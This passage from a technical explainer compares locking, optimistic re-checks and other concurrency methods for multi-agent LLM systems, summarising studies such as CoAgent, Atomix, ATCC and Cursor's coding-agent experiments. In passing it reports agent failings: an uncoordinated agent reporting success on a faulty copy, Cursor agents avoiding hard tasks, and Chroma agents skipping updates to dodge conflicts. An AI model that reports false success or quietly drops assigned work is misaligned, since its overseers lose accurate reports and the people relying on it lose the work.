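The cost model above relies on assumed rates of change, but several 2026 studies tested locks and re-checks with actual language models and measured the delays and repeated work. The most direct comparison is in CoAgent, the study that recorded two agents leaving a faulty image in a cluster.

Lyu and colleagues took five office tasks from WorkBench, a simulated workplace with email, calendars and customer records. Another five were repair tasks from AIOpsLab, where an agent works on a live cluster managed by Kubernetes, software that runs programs across many machines. The original tasks don't conflict, so the researchers wrote a second task to clash with each one. They ran each of the ten pairs ten times under every method, using DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a low-cost model. A trial passed if the final state matched what the agents would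 have produced by working one after the other, in either order.

The tokens in this table are the fragments of text that model providers charge for, not fencing tokens.

| Method | Speed compared with taking turns | Tokens compared with taking turns | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coordination | About 1.5 times | About the same | 87% of trials failed |
| Two-phase locking | 1.04 times | Higher, no average given | 0.81 deadlocks per trial |
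| Optimistic control | 0.93 times | 1.83 times | 0.95 aborts per trial |
| CoAgent's own method | 1.4 times | 1.15 times | An agent misjudged a notice in 5% of trials |

Uncoordinated agents were fast but passed only 13% of trials. Their speedup was less than twofold because a pair finishes only when its slower agent does. Locking eliminated nearly all of that speedup. Agents start by reading widely, so both soon held shared locks on many of the same items, and each had to wait for the other before it could write.

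Optimistic control was slower than taking turns. Dividing the 83% of extra tokens by 0.95 aborts shows that each abort added almost as many tokens as running both tasks once. Restarting one of two agents with equally long tasks should add about half that many, so the aborted agents probably tended to have the longer tasks.

Locks also do better under the cost model here. The agents had no reviewer to wait for and worked throughout the gap, so repeating the work took as long as the whole gap, while waiting for a lock took about half that time.

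Because the researchers built every conflict by hand, these averages describe pairs of tasks that are likely to clash. They don't show how often ordinary tasks clash, and pairs that don't clash would lose much less speed under either method. If a team already knows that two short tasks conflict, it might as well run them one after the other, because locking saved only 4% over that and needed a deadlock detector and a way to undo half-finished work.

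### One pair of agents under each method

In the cluster example, one agent repairs three services that are running a faulty image, and the other makes a trial copy of one of them. Engineers call this a canary release, because the copy later receives a small share of live traffic to reveal any problems. Lyu and colleagues timed the pair under each method:

| Method | Total time | What happened to the copying agent |
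|---|---|---|
| Taking turns | 50.2 s | It worked before or after the repair |
| No coordination | 31.8 s | It copied the faulty image and reported success |
| Two-phase locking | 53.1 s | The system aborted it after about 16 s, and it started again |
| Optimistic control | 63.7 s | It finished, failed the check and repeated about 32 s of work |
| CoAgent | 32.8 s | It received a notice at 15.7 s and corrected one setting |

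With locks, the repairing agent had listed all the services, so it held a lock on the whole list, including services that didn't exist yet. The copying agent couldn't add its copy, and the repairing agent couldn't change the service that the copying agent had read. The system broke the deadlock by aborting the copying agent. When the copying agent restarted, the repairing agent held a write lock that blocked its first read, and it had to wait again. It spent about 21 seconds suspended and lost all its earlier work.

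Under optimistic control, the copying agent started by looking through the whole cluster. All three repairs therefore changed something it had read, although only one affected its copy. The agent couldn't tell from the failed check which of the things it had read mattered, so it redid everything.

The check also came late. If the system had aborted the agent at the first conflict, about 16 seconds in, the agent could have finished after about 47 seconds, slightly faster than taking turns, provided that the other two repairs didn't cause another abort. The paper describes its optimistic method as aborting agents at the first conflict, which doesn't match this run. The late check may therefore explain some of the method's poor performance.

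### Telling the agent what changed

When the repairing agent changes the service, CoAgent sends the copying agent the new value instead of blocking or restarting that agent. The copying agent reads the service again, finds that only the image in its copy is wrong, and uses one command to replace the image. This took 6.4 seconds from the repair to the correction, compared with about 29 seconds for the optimistic restart.

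For this to work with several agents, CoAgent ranks them before they start and aims for the result they would have produced by working one after another in that order. It follows three rules:

- An agent's readings include changes by agents ranked before it, but not by agents ranked after it.
- When an agent changes something that a later-ranked agent has already read, the later one gets a notice before its next step. It then decides whether the change matters and repairs only the affected steps.
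- Changes take effect on the live system immediately. If they arrive in the wrong order, the software undoes the later-ranked ones, makes the earlier-ranked one, and reapplies the rest where necessary.

Without ranks, notices can go back and forth forever. Suppose *x* and *y* are both 8. One agent has to set *x* to half of *y*, and the other has to set *y* to half of *x*. Each change makes the other agent's answer wrong, so they keep halving. With ranks, the first agent sets *x* to 4 and ignores later changes to *y*. The second may already have set *y* to 4 from the old *x*, but after the notice it sets *y* to 2 and stops. The final values, 4 and 2, are the same as if the agents had taken turns.

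In the cluster, the repairing agent ranks earlier, so it doesn't need information about the trial copy, which doesn't exist in the ranked order until the repairs are complete.

The agent received the notice but misjudged its relevance in five of 100 trials (5%), so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 11%. A stronger model should make this mistake less often. Still, a misjudged notice can leave a wrong result that nobody knows about, while a deadlock or a failed check mostly causes delay.

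CoAgent also allows wrong results temporarily. The trial copy was set to use the faulty image until the agent corrected it, which did no harm because no instance of the copy was running yet. If an agent put a wrong price on a live shop page, customers could order at that price before the agent corrected it.

Irreversible actions can't follow the third rule, because the software can't undo an email or a payment. CoAgent refuses these actions until every agent with an earlier rank has finished, then notifies the waiting agent that it may proceed. The tenth agent in the order therefore waits for nine others, even if its email is unrelated to their work. Lyu and colleagues give no timings for these waits, so the 1.4-fold speedup may not apply to agents that mostly send emails or make payments.

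The notices cover only changes made through CoAgent's own tools. If a person attached the storage volume through the cloud provider's website, the agent about to delete it wouldn't get a notice. Each tool also has to declare what it reads and writes, and tools that make reversible changes need a way to undo them.

Writing these tools could be a lot of work, so Lyu and colleagues had another agent do it. Over 71 repair tasks with a stronger model, it built 25 tools. The twelve that changed the cluster all had a working undo. Agents using the tools completed 63 tasks, compared with 45 for agents that typed ordinary commands, and took 20% less time. The improvement came mainly from the tool list, which served as a checklist of likely faults, so it isn't evidence that the notices help. The result does suggest that preparing the tools needn't make an agent slower.

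### Locks that are too short or too broad

A lock that covers too little of an agent's work can fail to protect it, and one that covers too many things can delay agents that have no conflict. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) measured both problems with agents handling retail orders. Each agent read an order, paused to plan, and then changed it. In one test, some agents tried to cancel an order while others tried to change its delivery address. In another, every agent had a separate order.

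Atomix records what each agent reads and changes. It lets reversible actions run immediately, but holds irreversible ones until no earlier work on the same records is outstanding and the agent's readings are still current. The results below are for four agents with a scripted planning pause:

| Method | Conflicting changes per run, same order | Average wait, same order | Average wait, separate orders |
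|---|---|---|---|
| No coordination | 4.97 | 0 ms | 0 ms |
| Lock around each call | 4.91 | 0 ms | 0 ms |
| One lock around the whole workflow | 0 | 112 ms | 45 ms |
| Optimistic check | 0 | 0 ms | 0 ms |
| Atomix | 0 | 0 ms | 0 ms |

Locking each call made almost no difference, because the order could change after an agent released its first lock and before it took the second. The workflow lock prevented this, but all the agents shared it, so they had to wait even when working on separate orders.

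These waits fit a simple queue. If *n* agents arrive together and each holds the lock for a time *h*, the average wait is

*h*(*n* − 1)/2.

The measured waits of 45 ms for four agents and 105 ms for eight both imply that each agent held the lock for about 30 ms. In a larger test, agents waited 564 ms on average when there were 16 of them and 2,369 ms when there were 64, which is consistent with each agent holding the lock for 75 ms. If each agent held the lock for 45 seconds, four of them would wait 68 seconds on average and 64 would wait almost 24 minutes. Giving every order its own lock would remove the wait for agents working on separate orders.

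The paper gives two figures for how many changes the optimistic check rejected. The main text reports 3,000 rejections in 100 runs with four agents, or 30 per run. A note to the results reports that when GPT-4o-mini did the planning, there were 3 rejections per run with four agents and 7 with eight. The lower figures make more sense because when agents race to change the same order, one succeeds and the rest fail. The 3,000 should probably be 300, unless it includes repeated attempts in the scripted test.

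Even at the lower rate, rejections add up quickly when many agents need the same record. If all the rejected agents retry together and one succeeds each time, four agents need 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10 attempts, and eight need 36. With a lock, eight agents need eight attempts, though most of them wait a long time. So if the model is expensive and the delay is acceptable, a lock on that one record is better.

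Conflicts still create extra work for Atomix despite its zeros, because it also aborts and retries an agent whose reading has gone stale. Mohammadi and colleagues don't report these retries separately. In a further test with GPT-4o-mini and random tool failures, waiting took 635 ms per run with Atomix and 1,651 ms with the workflow lock.

Locks and optimistic checks were about equally good at preventing errors. When 10% of tool calls failed at random, 81% of runs with the workflow lock had no conflicting, outdated, duplicated or wrongly sent actions, compared with 82% with optimistic checks and 84% with Atomix. These differences could easily be due to chance. When 30% of calls failed, the figures were 62%, 62% and 65%. At least in this test, locks and optimistic checks differed mainly in whether agents had to wait or repeat work.

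### Emails that should not be sent

Neither a lock nor a re-check helps if the agent sends an email before finding out that its task has failed. Mohammadi and colleagues tested this with 500 emails that should not have gone out, 100 for each of five reasons: a tool had failed, the agent had chosen a different plan, a reading was stale, a final check had rejected the task, or the task had timed out.

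| Method | Invalid emails sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Undo the completed steps after a failure | 400 |
| Return to a saved point and try again | 200 |
| Try-Confirm/Cancel | 0 |
| Lock, log and rollback, with emails held back | 0 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix with email wrongly labelled as reversible | 300 |

The successful methods held each email until the rest of the task had succeeded. They weren't blocking everything, since all the methods also delivered the 500 valid emails. Undoing completed steps worked only when the final check rejected the task. In other cases, the email had already been sent before the steps were undone.

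The researchers expected that all 500 emails would be sent with an optimistic check alone, because the check covers the records an agent read and does not hold emails back. They inferred this from the check's design and did not measure it.

Atomix's advantage over the other successful methods was that it took less programming, at about 17 lines per tool compared with about 50 for Try-Confirm/Cancel. But those lines have to be correct, since one wrong label let through 300 emails, as the last row of the table shows. In another test, Atomix let through all 22 actions that were invalid for reasons other than a conflict, until the researchers added a specific check for them.

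### A lock that discards work

In *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies in Multi-Agent Large Language Model*, Khan (2026) recommends locks where wasted model output would be worse than agents failing to work together on the same item. Locks gained almost nothing in CoAgent, but that doesn't necessarily contradict Khan's recommendation, because Khan's system silently drops an agent's operation if the agent can't get the lock, instead of making it wait.

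In a scripted test of 700 runs, the lock eliminated outdated writes but dropped 285 operations (40.7%), while the optimistic method aborted 145. In a test with GPT-4o, an editor and a reviewer worked on the same document, and the lock discarded the reviewer's work in all 100 sessions. The "missed collaboration" in Khan's recommendation can therefore mean losing an entire review.

The lock didn't prevent wasted model output either. Khan notes that the software could have skipped the model call after failing to get the lock, but it made the call anyway and discarded the answer. The recommendation would make more sense for a version that checks the lock first and tells the agent to try again later.

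Khan's cost measurements favour optimistic checks when conflicts are rare. In a three-agent workflow for handling support tickets, locked sessions cost 62% more than unprotected ones with GPT-4o and 124% more with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The optimistic method showed no clear difference in average cost, although a comparison of matched sessions on a different workload found that it used about 8% more tokens. It let outdated readings through in 3% of the support sessions because it didn't check agents that only read and passed on a decision. Khan recommends a stricter optimistic method that checks these agents too.

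These costs don't reflect whether the task was completed. In the document test, the optimistic method had a low cost, but it rejected the reviewer's work every time, so no review was finished.

A separate test with up to 16 agents did count the repeated work. Over 155 sessions with GPT-4o-mini, the percentage increase in token use was about 1.08 times the abort rate, so aborting 10% of the time added about 11% and aborting 50% of the time added about 54%. Each abort wasted roughly one model response. In CoAgent, an abort could discard a whole task with many steps, which helps explain why its optimistic method did so much worse. Checking after each step instead of at the end of a task can therefore save many tokens if the steps can stand on their own.

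Many of the outdated readings were harmless. Khan gave agents the same prompt twice, once with the outdated value and once with the current one, and compared their decisions. The reviewer's decision changed in all 43 cases and the support engineer's in 18 of 33, but the editor's didn't change in any of 100. The editor was writing a definition that didn't depend on the document's existing content, so a version test would have needlessly rejected its work every time. This supports CoAgent's approach of letting agents judge changes, although another model made some of Khan's comparisons.

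Khan also searched 600 existing logs from six multi-agent systems and found no outdated writes of this kind. These were the logs Khan's software could read, just under half of the 1,242 available, and few of them showed agents reading and changing the same data. But when Khan gave three agents a shared workspace modelled on a common programming template, outdated writes occurred in 90 of 100 sessions. Developers can therefore avoid most of this overhead by giving agents separate data where the task allows it.

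### Cursor's twenty agents

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, tried both methods on much larger projects. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, a January 2026 company post by Lin, describes agents that chose their own tasks from a shared file. An agent had to lock the file to claim a task, so that no other agent would take the same one. Twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three and spent most of their time waiting.

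If each agent holds a lock for a fraction *f* of its working time, the group can't produce more than 1/*f* agents' worth of work. Output equal to two or three agents would mean that each held the lock for a third to a half of its working time, which suggests that the agents held it for much longer than claiming a task should take. If claiming a task took 1% of an agent's time, as many as 100 agents could share the lock before it became the limit.

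Lin reports that agents held locks too long or forgot to release them. Some crashed while holding a lock, tried to take one they already had, or changed the file without locking it. Leases would have helped with the forgotten locks, and rejecting unlocked writes would have stopped agents from changing the file without a lock. The experiment is therefore better evidence about language models managing their own locks than about a database managing locks for them.

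Cursor then switched to optimistic control, which Lin calls simpler and more robust. But the agents avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes, and the project went for long periods without progress. Lin blames the lack of hierarchy, which left no agent responsible for the hard parts. Failed writes may also have discouraged large changes, but Lin reports no test of either explanation.

Cursor got better results by dividing the agents into planners, which created tasks, and workers, which each completed one task without coordinating with the others. Hundreds of workers could then push changes to the same branch of the code with few conflicts. Cursor had also assigned an agent to combine changes and resolve conflicts, but removed it because it caused more delays than it prevented. The workers could already handle conflicts themselves.

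This is one company's account of its own product, without a controlled comparison or error rates. Several things changed between the versions, so the improvement can't be credited to dropping locks alone. The post is still useful because the projects were far larger than the academic tests. In one, a group of agents worked on a web browser for almost a week and wrote over a million lines of code.

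Locks can work better when they cover smaller pieces. In *AgentRoom* (2026), coding agents announce which file they are working on, and the others are expected to leave it alone. The main test had no semantic conflicts, which are changes that merge as text but don't work together. The rate was 5–10% in an earlier system that let agents edit the same text simultaneously. Cursor's editor, Claude Code and JetBrains' AI assistant use similar file claims. However, these claims don't protect what an agent has only read, which was the problem in the Kubernetes cluster.

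### How long agents work in practice

The academic tests used short tasks. In the cluster example, the two agents needed about 50 seconds in total when they took turns, and the planning step in Atomix took less than a second. The cluster tasks were close to ordinary use in length, since Anthropic found a median of about 45 seconds for Claude Code. That median stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for several months, but it comes from interactive sessions up to early 2026, so we can infer little from it about agents that people leave running overnight.

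Blahunka (2026), in *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting*, timed an overnight run in which Claude Code agents built 11 features for a phone app, one at a time. The run took 14.6 hours, about 80 minutes per feature. For each feature, a managing agent approved a plan, another agent built and tested it, and two reviewers checked the result. The model was working for 26% of the time. Much of the rest was spent on tests, builds and checks in a simulated phone.

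If an agent like this locked part of the code for the whole 80 minutes, even an infinitely fast model would shorten the lock by only about 21 minutes. If a re-check at the end failed, the agent would have to rerun many of the tests as well as repeat the reasoning. This was one developer's project, and the software that sorted the log put an estimated 10% of the time in the wrong category. But it shows that the model's thinking doesn't always take up most of the gap. Yang and colleagues assumed that it does when they compared it with tool calls lasting milliseconds.

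People are also giving agents larger jobs. According to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*, by May 2026, 70.2% of sampled individual users of its coding agent, Codex, had made at least one request that would take a person more than an hour, and 25.6% had made at least one that would take more than eight hours. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues report in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that the share of users making requests of more than eight hours had grown nearly tenfold since the start of the year.

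These figures estimate how long the work would take a person, not how long the agent ran. Virtualization Review's *Codex Study Points to Work's Agentic AI Future with Some Surprises* (2026) adds that a model made the estimates and that the sample included only people who had allowed OpenAI to train on their requests.

More than 10% of Codex users also had at least three agents running at once at some point each week. Those agents may have been working on unrelated projects, so this doesn't measure conflicts. When agents share a project, the length of each change matters more than the length of the whole run. Cursor's longest reported run, which converted its own code to a different framework, took over three weeks. In Cursor's system of planners and workers, each worker pushes its changes as soon as it finishes a task, so no lock or re-check has to cover the whole three weeks.

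## Combining unlocked planning with a short final lock

The storage volume needs protection for only a few seconds, while the software checks and deletes it. A common procedure therefore leaves everything unlocked during planning and approval, and takes a lock only at the end:

1. The agent reads what it needs. Its software records the version of each reading and the premises that depend on it.
2. The agent proposes the action and the reviewer approves it. Nobody holds a lock during this time.
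3. When the job is ready to run, the software locks the records behind the premises.
4. With the locks in place, it tests the premises again. If one is false, it releases the locks and sends the task back to the agent.
5. If they all hold, it carries out the action.
6. When the action has finished, it releases the locks.

The lock has to come before the test, or another team could attach the volume between the two. It shouldn't start at approval, because it would then last through the several minutes the deletion job spends in a queue.

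| Time | Nobody attaches the volume | Another team attaches it at noon |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The agent finds the volume unattached | The agent finds the volume unattached |
| 12:00 | Nothing changes | The attachment succeeds |
| 13:50 | The reviewer approves | The reviewer approves |
| 14:00:00 | The software locks the volume | The software locks the volume |
| 14:00:01 | The test passes and the deletion starts | The test fails and the software releases the lock |
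| 14:00:04 | The deletion finishes and the software releases the lock | The other team is still using the volume |

The lock lasts at most four seconds instead of four hours. If somebody tries to attach the volume every two hours on average, this reduces the number of people who have to wait from two per deletion to about one per 1,800 deletions.

The approval still goes stale as often as it would with re-checking alone. In the cost model above, if the lock lasts *s* hours, the expected cost is

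(e<sup>λ*T*</sup> − 1)(*R* + *H*) + *k*λ*s*²/2.

The second part is about a thousandth of a second here. The short lock therefore closes the interval between test and action with almost no delay, but only a long lock reduces the repeated work.

If the target can test every premise in one request, a conditional write gives the same protection without a separate lock. The short lock is more useful when the premises are in several records or when testing them requires a program. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* compares these options for sixteen kinds of infrastructure change on a PostgreSQL database, with a second program changing the data at the worst possible moment. When the software checked and wrote in separate steps, 45.5% of runs made an unsafe change, the same share as with no check. No unsafe changes occurred in 3,520 runs when the software put the condition into the write, or when it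 read, checked and wrote inside a protected transaction.

The same experiments show why the software should record the versions in step 1 instead of relying on the model to copy them. When the models supplied the version numbers, 4.9% of decisions led to an unsafe change. One small model, Phi-4-mini, gave a wrong number in 43.7% of its proposals. A wrong number usually blocks the action, but sometimes it matches the record's new version after a harmful change. When the software supplied the number from its own record, no unsafe changes got through.

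### What the short lock leaves exposed

The final lock and test cover only the listed premises. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, the test missed all five hazards outside the listed conditions. The software may also be unable to lock some listed premises, for example if the volume's only backup is with another company that doesn't offer locks. It can at least test those premises last, so the results are as fresh as possible when it acts.

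Some actions also take a long time to finish. If the provider needs 40 minutes to erase a large volume, the lock has to last 40 minutes, even if the provider accepts the request in a second. Otherwise, somebody could attach the volume while it is half-erased. If the lock is a lease, the software has to keep renewing it.

Starting with a quick step that makes the rest safe can shorten the critical part. The provider could mark the volume "being deleted" if it is unattached, and refuse attachments from then on. The erasure can then take as long as it needs. The mark is still a lock, but it blocks access only to a volume that the provider has already started to delete. Where no such step exists, splitting the action into smaller pieces at least leaves more chances to stop.

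### Letting software decide when to lock

The procedure above has a natural point for taking the lock, just after the job leaves the queue. An agent that works directly in a database without a reviewer has no such point. In *ATCC*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that searches a database for flights and books a seat. Its transactions lasted about 20 seconds on average, almost 70,000 times as long as the 0.3 milliseconds of an ordinary transaction.

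| Phase | Share of queries | Share of rows used |
|---|---|---|
| Exploring routes and airlines | 50% | 59% |
| Narrowing down the options | 28% | 38% |
| Booking | 23% | 3% |

More than 90% of the writes happened in the booking phase. Locking only the rows used in that phase would leave most of the data unlocked, though the software would still have to re-check earlier readings that the booking relied on. Failing that check wastes a lot of work. The agent often had to repeat 8 to 15 queries, and an abort wasted up to 100,300 tokens.

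ATCC starts every transaction without locks and monitors it. Long pauses between queries suggest that the agent has done a lot of reasoning, and repeated use of the same rows suggests that it is settling on a choice. ATCC also tracks how many of the rows are in heavy demand and how often the transaction has failed. A policy trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with scored outcomes) then selects whether to continue without locks, lock some of the rows, or raise the transaction's priority.

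Before ATCC locks a row that the agent has already read, it checks that the row hasn't changed since. If the row has changed, ATCC aborts the transaction immediately so that the agent doesn't waste more work. At the end, ATCC locks the rows to be written, checks that the rows the agent read without locking haven't changed, and then writes.

ATCC uses priority to decide who gets a contested lock. Priority rises with the number of queries, the time spent reasoning or waiting, and the number of failures, so an agent that would lose a lot of work can take a lock from a transaction that is easy to repeat. ATCC also delays its writes until the end, so ordinary transactions can read the old value of a locked row until then.

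Zhou and colleagues report that ATCC completes up to four orders of magnitude more agent transactions than existing methods, or about 10,000 times as many. The gains they give for named methods are much smaller:

| Test | Compared with | Agent transactions completed by ATCC |
|---|---|---|
| Flight booking | Wound-Wait, a form of two-phase locking | 2 times as many |
| Flight booking | Silo, an optimistic method | 2.5 times |
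| Synthetic, moderate conflict | Polaris, optimistic with priorities | 18.1 times |
| Synthetic, moderate conflict | Polyjuice, a learned policy for fixed programs | 76.9 times |
| Synthetic, heavy conflict | Wound-Wait | 2.2 times |
| Synthetic, heavy conflict | MOCC, a mixture of both methods | 3.1 times |

Under heavy conflict, several rivals completed almost no agent transactions. Dividing by a number close to zero can give an enormous ratio, which is probably where the 10,000 comes from. That figure reflects how badly those methods handle long transactions more than how well ATCC does. ATCC's advantage over Wound-Wait was about twofold in both tests.

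Other users gained more. In the flight test, Wound-Wait completed only about a tenth as many transactions as ATCC, counting ordinary ones. Silo completed about as many as ATCC but kept rejecting the agents' transactions in favour of short ones.

ATCC also used about 60% fewer tokens than Silo, 13,000 per booking instead of 33,000. Zhou and colleagues estimated these figures by multiplying an assumed 2,703 tokens per query by the number of queries and attempts. The synthetic tests are further from real use because they replaced the model with pauses of 1 to 20 milliseconds between queries.

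None of these tests included a wait for approval. ATCC holds each lock until the transaction ends, which is reasonable for 20 seconds. But if a reviewer had to approve the seat, locks taken while the agent was narrowing down its options would last through the wait. With a human reviewer, it is better to plan in one transaction and take the locks in another, after approval.

### When the re-check keeps failing

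When premises often become false, a long proposal may fail its re-check many times. The usual remedy, after a set number of failures, is to hold locks throughout the next attempt so that it can't fail the check. Kung and Robinson's version blocks every other writer in the database. A less restrictive version locks only the records that the failed attempt used.

With a limit of three failures and one change every two hours, the average for a four-hour proposal falls from 7.4 attempts to 3.3, but 65% of proposals reach the limit and hold a lock for four hours. With one change every 20 hours, fewer than 1% do. The rule is therefore a safeguard that adds little locking when conflicts are rare. When conflicts are common, most proposals fail three times and then lock anyway, so a team might as well lock from the start.

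The gentler version works only if the next attempt uses the same records as the failed one, which database researchers call *access invariance*. A conventional program often has this property because it runs the same code again. In the flight test, however, repeated runs of the same request shared less than half of their plans. Zhou and colleagues argue that locking the records from a failed run is useless if the agent then reads different ones.

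This matters less when a proposal lists its premises. Even if the agent reasons differently the second time, deleting the volume still depends on its attachments and backups, so the software can lock those. It should also arrange for a reviewer to be ready before the locked attempt starts, so that the lock only has to cover about twenty minutes of work and a prompt decision, rather than an afternoon of waiting for review.

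### Reserving an amount

When the premise is about a quantity, the system can protect it through a long wait without locking the whole record. In *The Escrow Transactional Method* (1986), O'Neil proposed setting aside only the amount a transaction needs. The database tracks the lowest and highest values the total could reach, depending on which pending transactions go through. It grants a request only if every transaction's conditions would hold in all of those cases.

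O'Neil's example starts with 100 items in stock:

| Event | Lowest possible stock | Highest possible stock |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 |
| Job 1 reserves 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Job 2 asks for 50, on condition that at least 20 remain | Refused | Refused |
| Job 2 reserves 20, on condition that at least 30 remain | 30 | 100 |
| Job 1 asks for another 20 | Refused | Refused |
| Job 3 prepares to return 30 | 30 | 130 |
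| Job 1 goes ahead | 30 | 80 |
| Job 2 cancels | 50 | 80 |
| Job 3 goes ahead | 80 | 80 |

Job 1's second request fails because it could reduce the stock to 10, and the database has already promised Job 2 that at least 30 will remain. Every request gets an immediate answer, so jobs can't deadlock. However, the database can't predict cancellations, so it may refuse a request that would have turned out fine. Here, Job 2 cancels after the database refuses Job 1's request.

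O'Neil designed the method partly for human decisions. A clerk could enter a provisional order, tell the customer the price and delivery date, and wait for an answer while other clerks kept selling the same product. An agent's reviewer is in much the same position as that customer. If ten agents each propose an £80 refund from a £1,000 budget, they can reserve £800 and leave £200 for everyone else. With an exclusive lock on the budget, only one proposal could wait for review at a time.

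If a computer or network fails, the unfinished job ties up only its own share, whereas an unfinished booking in the two-phase commit example could lock the count of all remaining seats. An abandoned proposal can still tie up its share indefinitely unless its reservation expires, as reservations do in Try-Confirm/Cancel.

The method relies on additions and subtractions giving the same total in any order. It doesn't work for a condition like "no machine is using this volume", which can't be divided into amounts. Reserving £80 doesn't ensure that the customer still deserves the refund, so the software has to re-check the other premises before paying.

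### Working on a private copy

Engineers designing complicated products had a similar problem with long transactions in the 1980s. *A Transaction Mechanism for Engineering Design Databases*, by Kim, Lorie and colleagues, describes systems in which an engineer copied part of a design from a public database into a private one, changed it, and then returned it for others to use. Kim and colleagues found this too rigid for teams. Programmers now do something similar with *git worktrees*, which are separate working copies of a code project, often giving each agent its own.

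A private copy keeps the agent's view steady while it reasons, but doesn't stop the originals from changing. In the earlier example of the renamed function, the new program would pass its tests in the first agent's private copy, where the old name still exists. The agents changed different files, so the merge may produce a broken program without a warning. The final check therefore has to test the combined version.

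In *Agent Swarms are a Distributed Systems Problem*, Escriva describes how this approach failed at Chroma, which makes a search database. Chroma's agents read batches of company data and update a shared wiki. A batch can take several minutes, and the agents find the relevant pages by searching, so nobody can list those pages in advance.

In an early version, agents made their changes separately and git merged them. Escriva reports that this wasted more finished work than anything else the company tried. Of the updates that agents abandoned, half failed because what the agent had read was out of date, three-eighths failed after repeated conflicts, and only one-eighth were unnecessary. Several agents said they would skip a page to avoid further conflicts, so useful information never reached the wiki.

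Chroma now locks each page when an agent first reads it, and holds the lock until the agent finishes or an older batch needs the page. If an older batch needs it, the newer agent loses its locks and has to retry, but the edits it has already made stay in place, and it can see them when it retries. Each page update is still a transaction, so readers never see a partly updated page.

This goes against the advice to plan without locks because the work is different. Half of a trip can be worse than none, unlike half of a batch of wiki updates, which is still useful. The agents also had no reviewer to wait for. Escriva gives no speeds for the two versions, so the account is better evidence of how merging can fail than of how much the locks slowed the agents.

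### Actions that can't be undone

None of these methods can undo a sent email, so irreversible steps like this are safest last, after the final re-check has passed. CoAgent and Atomix also put them there.

Crashes are still a problem, because software that fails after sending an email but before recording that it did can't tell on restart whether to send it again. Many payment services solve this with an *idempotency key*, a unique label on each request that lets the service recognise a repeat and avoid charging twice. Ordinary email has no dependable equivalent. The software can record its intention before sending, but after a crash it still has to risk either sending a duplicate or not sending the email at all. A duplicate fire warning is better than none, but a person should check a bank transfer of unknown status before anyone repeats it.

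In *OptiMA*, Çalıkyılmaz, Groppe and colleagues (2026) argue for locking from the start when a job includes irreversible actions. OptiMA is a framework for systems with more than a hundred agents. In one example, one agent buys museum tickets and another buys tickets for a canal tour. Each checks the calendar, pays, and enters the time. If both check before either makes an entry, they may buy tickets for overlapping times. OptiMA therefore makes each job lock all the shared tools it will need, here the calendar and the payment service, before it starts, and hold them until it finishes or fails. All jobs take their locks in the same order, which prevents deadlock.

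Çalıkyılmaz and colleagues reject optimistic methods because these abort too many jobs, and an abort can't undo a purchase. But an abort leaves a purchase to undo only if the software buys before the final check. If it waits for the check to pass before buying, a failed check wastes only the planning. Their argument is stronger for a job with several purchases in which each choice depends on the one before, because there is no single final point at which to check everything.

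OptiMA also needs to know in advance which tools each job will use, which it learns from templates written by the developers. Its locks cover only the agents' own tools, so someone outside the system can still buy the last museum ticket. The locks also make other jobs wait while an agent works. Scheduling the jobs to reduce conflicts improved performance by up to about 16%.

### Undoing completed steps

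When the steps are reversible, a long job doesn't need to hold locks from start to finish. In *SAGAS*, Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) divided long transactions into a series of short ones, with other transactions able to run between them. Each short transaction takes effect immediately and has a *compensating transaction* that can make up for it later. The database guarantees that either the whole series finishes or the compensating transactions repair the effects of the part that ran.

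For a trip, the agent books the flight, then the room, then the car. If the car booking fails, the software cancels the room and then the flight. Unlike two-phase commit, this doesn't require the companies to hold anything for each other. But the traveller may have to pay a cancellation fee, and the hotel may have lost another customer who wanted the room.

Compensation can't always restore the original state. Oxide, which makes cloud servers, uses a saga to delete disks, and one step marks the disk as destroyed. If the saga fails and rolls back, the software marks the disk as faulty instead of restoring its old status, because other steps may already have made it unusable. Similarly, the storage volume's data couldn't be recovered once erasure had begun, so the final re-check has to come before that step.

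*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to AI agents. Its software logs every tool call. When a call fails, the software retries it if the fault looks temporary, then tries an alternative tool, and finally undoes the earlier steps in an order that respects their dependencies. On complex problems, it was at least 1.5 to 8 times better in time and token use than methods that use a language model to plan the recovery.

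RAC treats a tool as having no side effects if there is no known way to undo it. This is correct for a search but wrong for sending an email. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes a safer approach: developers classify actions as fully, partly or not compensable, and those that are not compensable need explicit authorisation. An unclassified tool should be treated as not compensable until somebody has checked it.

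Few agent systems can undo their steps. *Always-On Agents* found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of the 435 works it surveyed. Even when a system can roll back, other agents may have acted on a step before the software reverses it. For example, a second agent may have booked a restaurant near the hotel before the software cancels the room. A saga also doesn't protect against stale premises, so the software should re-check its premises before each step.

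### Matching the method to the action

The best method can change even within one database. In *Adaptive Concurrency Control*, Tang, Jiang and Elmore tested three methods on three kinds of short transaction, and each method was fastest on one kind. The fastest method was between 1.9 and 4.5 times as fast as the slowest. The optimistic method was fastest when conflicts were rare, and locking when they were common, unless the data could be divided so that most transactions used only one part.

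The most important factors for agents are who controls the resource, how long the gap lasts, how much work a failed check wastes, and whether anyone can undo the action. If several rows of the table fit, a job can combine them. For example, it can reserve the money for a refund and re-check the order just before paying.

| Control over the resource | Length of the gap | Cost of redoing the work | Can the action be undone? | Suitable method |
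|---|---|---|---|---|
| The target can test all the premises itself | Any | Low or moderate | Yes or no | Conditional write |
| Everyone has to use the same lock | Hours, mostly waiting for approval | Low or moderate | Yes or no | Plan without locks, then lock, re-check and act |
| Everyone has to use the same lock | Hours, with repeated failures | High | Yes or no | Have a reviewer ready and lock the premises for the next attempt |
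| Everyone has to use the same lock, and the job's needs are known | Seconds or minutes | High | No, and several steps are irreversible | Lock everything before the first step |
| The system can divide a quantity into shares | Hours | Any | Yes or no | Reserve the amount and re-check the other premises |
| The seller offers temporary holds | Up to the expiry time | Any | Often not after confirmation | Reserve, get approval, then confirm |
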